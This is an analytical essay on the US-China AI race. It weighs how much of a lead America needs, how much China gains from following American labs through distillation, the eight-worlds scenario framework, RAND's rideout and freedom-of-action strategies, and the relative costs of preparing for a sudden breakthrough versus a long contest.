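Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, went to Washington in the autumn and heard several people say that America should extend its lead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In an essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, she argues that no lead will ever feel big enough.

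Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but Americans keep finding other reasons to worry. Qian examines six: China's talent, electricity, data, commercial success, popular open models and fast adoption. She thinks most of them matter little to the frontier and many rest on misleading claims.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. China's advantage in data is also doubtful. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

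She concludes that anxiety about China could become a permanent argument against regulation. She seems right about the psychology. Officials who worry when America leads by seven months could easily worry when it leads by 14, particularly if they believe that one hidden Chinese advance could decide everything. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises the related problem of how China would react if America ever got the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants.

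Her argument is less convincing about adoption. Someone who expects a long contest may care more about factories and foreign customers than about having the best model, and may reasonably fear China's strength in those areas even if America is comfortably ahead at the frontier. But that person has little reason to oppose a slowdown at the frontier, as long as companies can keep spreading the AI they already have.

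### What China would lose without models to follow

Another ChinaTalk essay from late 2026 argues that a slowdown in America would slow China too, contrary to what most people who fear a slowdown assume. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American laboratories. It compares China to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in a rival's slipstream. Chinese companies benefit from distillation, theft and proven methods, and also from training materials that become much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy them.

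The estimate starts with the average lag that Epoch AI measured, about seven months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, then calculated that American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead of China, given that they have about 16 times as much computing power and how AI has improved with computing power in the past. The institute estimated that distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months.

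Going from an equal share of computing power to a sixteenfold advantage takes four doublings. If they are worth 13 months in total, each is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation therefore helps China about as much as having four times as many chips would. This also means America could give up a lot of computing power and lose only part of its lead. The table extends this arithmetic and gives America's lead in months.

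| American computing power compared with China's | China can't follow | Following always closes half the gap | Following is always worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 times | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The third column is probably more realistic than the fourth, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. If so, American laboratories could stop using half of their computing power and still be nearly five months ahead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in AI research, would take away a chunk of America's lead but probably not all of it.

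In ChinaTalk's other scenario, laboratories build at the same speed but wait longer before they release each model. If they waited six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. But the gap between released models could look smaller, which might alarm the officials Qian describes. The delay also wouldn't slow a company that was using an unreleased model to build the next one, so it would do more to protect customers and bystanders than to prevent a loss of control inside a laboratory.

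Several of the calculation's assumptions could be wrong. Its estimate of the value of distillation is based on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with R1. It also treats computing power as the main source of progress, so Chinese researchers could progress faster than it predicts if they found better methods. ChinaTalk thinks this unlikely, because laboratories with more chips can test more ideas and American companies also learn from Chinese discoveries. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models.

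American companies may already be reducing how much China can copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives less protection against copying in programming, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on those actions.

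Even if the estimate is right, it gives America less than 14 months to spare. Chinese companies could keep learning from models that American companies have already released, so in a complete halt they would probably catch up in seven to 14 months. At the upper end, America could just about get the shorter of Amodei's two delays without an agreement, but a longer one would still need China's consent.

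### Eight possible worlds

In Foreign Affairs' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, suggest that Washington stop basing policy on a single set of assumptions about AI. They ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it remain "bounded and jagged" (very good at some things and poor at others)? Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier? Each question has two possible answers, which combine into eight possible worlds.

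| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten chip controls as far as possible, consider a new Manhattan Project, seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the frontier, slow down when safety requires it, reassure other countries |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier but concentrate on defences |
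| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences, or hold back |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Invest for the long term, keep chip controls, spread American AI early |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and public benefits |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI quickly, perhaps with open models |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Become the world's default supplier, as in the contest over 5G networks |

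Lasting dominance is most plausible in the first two worlds, where superintelligence is possible and others can't easily copy it. Superintelligence alone isn't enough, because in the third world everyone soon has it, and in the fourth the leader has only a short time to act, though it might use that time to block everyone else.

The table also helps explain the dispute about chips. Controls are most valuable in the first world and still useful in the fifth. In the third, they would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, but could otherwise buy time. The seventh is the only world in which Sullivan and Feldman say controls might backfire, and then only in extreme cases. Kessler's case for selling chips therefore fits a fairly narrow set of futures. America could slow down most easily in the second world, where it would have no rival close behind.

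Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly that policy would fail in the others. Spies and analysts would look for signs of a shift from one world to another, such as faster copying or a jump in Chinese investment. This is sensible, but the three questions aren't independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, which would turn the second world into the first. An American Manhattan Project, begun to prepare for that first and most dangerous world, might help create it much earlier.

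The real answers also fall in the middle. Catching up takes Chinese companies months, so it is neither easy nor hard, and DeepSeek's goals differ from the State Council's. Officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about which world they are in.

### Surviving the transition

RAND has published two strategies for a government that doesn't know how the race will end. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that America make its AI industry hard to knock out and prepare defences against whatever new weapons a rival's AI might produce, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, a force that can similarly survive, or "ride out", an attack can still strike back, so its owner doesn't have to fire first in a crisis.

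In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, Frelinger says countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about a technology nobody has yet. A leader who knows his country could survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack over a false rumour, and can wait for better information.

Rideout could also reduce the incentive to race, because good defences would raise the value of coming second in Abraham and colleagues' model. America could build its defences without China's agreement, but China would also need confidence in its own defences before it felt less pressure to race.

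A more resilient AI industry conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Protecting the armed forces, power grids and hospitals would alarm Beijing less than protecting the largest training centres. Rideout might also fail completely against a weapon that nobody had thought of.

### Keeping options open

RAND's other strategy, Freedom of Action, came out in September 2026. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), it aims to let America secure an advantage over rivals, and humanity survive with some control over its future, whatever path leads to superintelligence. Under the strategy, the government should spend money now so that it can still choose between approaches later, since nobody knows which will be best.

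It would pay for four things: a society that can live with advanced AI, tools to monitor AI and verify agreements, security agencies that can use AI well, and emergency plans that help citizens, companies and officials respond. The choice of approach then depends on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can live together safely
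- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage
- whether a country could suppress its rivals' AI programmes, or its own companies'

RAND describes seven possible approaches, each based on different assumptions. Under "Dominance", America leads and suppresses everyone else, which makes sense only if a decisive advantage is possible and America could keep it. A "Moratorium" needs countries to restrain themselves. Under "Deterrence", America stops its own most advanced work and forces others to stop, if necessary by destroying their programmes. "Co-Development" would have America and China build safe superintelligence together. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments, testing and recovery from accidents, and "Acceleration" relies on markets to make AI safe. If everything else fails, "Continuity of Society" would have America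 build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive.

This treats a decisive breakthrough as an open question, which seems right on the evidence so far. Clark thinks America is following something close to Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. He isn't a neutral judge, because his company, Anthropic, sells AI and argues for pacing, but the September accord does rely mostly on the companies' own promises.

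Some options also expire. A moratorium will get harder to enforce if Rendall and colleagues are right about ordinary hardware. Co-Development needs some trust, which years of trying to stay ahead of China may destroy. A government that keeps putting off the choice may eventually be left with only the most aggressive approaches.

### The cost of each mistake

If a government prepares for a decisive breakthrough that never comes, it will waste money and its companies will lose customers. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), though Kress expected no effect because other buyers were waiting. Over time, the government might also neglect schools, factories and ordinary businesses, and find that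 China had got more out of slightly worse AI. A rich country can recover from these mistakes, but it may not recover if its preparation included a reckless race that ended in war or the loss of control over an AI.

If a government prepares for a long contest and the contest ends suddenly, it could lose its independence. It may have sold its rival the chips that made the breakthrough possible, and left its nuclear command systems open to attack because it thought it had plenty of time. This is probably the worse of the two mistakes if a rival makes the breakthrough and can control the resulting AI. If the AI escapes its builder's control, a faster American programme wouldn't have helped, and might have made the disaster happen sooner.

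The chance of a breakthrough therefore doesn't settle by itself how a government should prepare. Suppose that domination by a rival would be a loss of 100, and that without preparation it has a probability of *p*. Better defences would cost 5 and halve that probability, reducing the expected loss by 50*p*, so they are worthwhile if *p* is above 10 per cent. Racing would also cost 5 and halve the probability, but it would add a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe, which is an expected loss of 10. It is worthwhile only if 50*p* is more than 15, which means *p* must be above 30 per cent. A government that puts *p* at 20 per cent should strengthen its defences but not race. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone can take a decisive breakthrough seriously and still oppose an all-out race.

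It also matters which mistakes a government can correct. It can lift a ban on chip sales next year but can't take back chips that companies have already sold. Even so, some customers may have switched to Huawei by the time the ban is lifted. A country that slows down can speed up again if it still has a lead. It is harder to call off a race once the other side has joined, or to rebuild neglected defences in the few months that a sudden breakthrough might leave.
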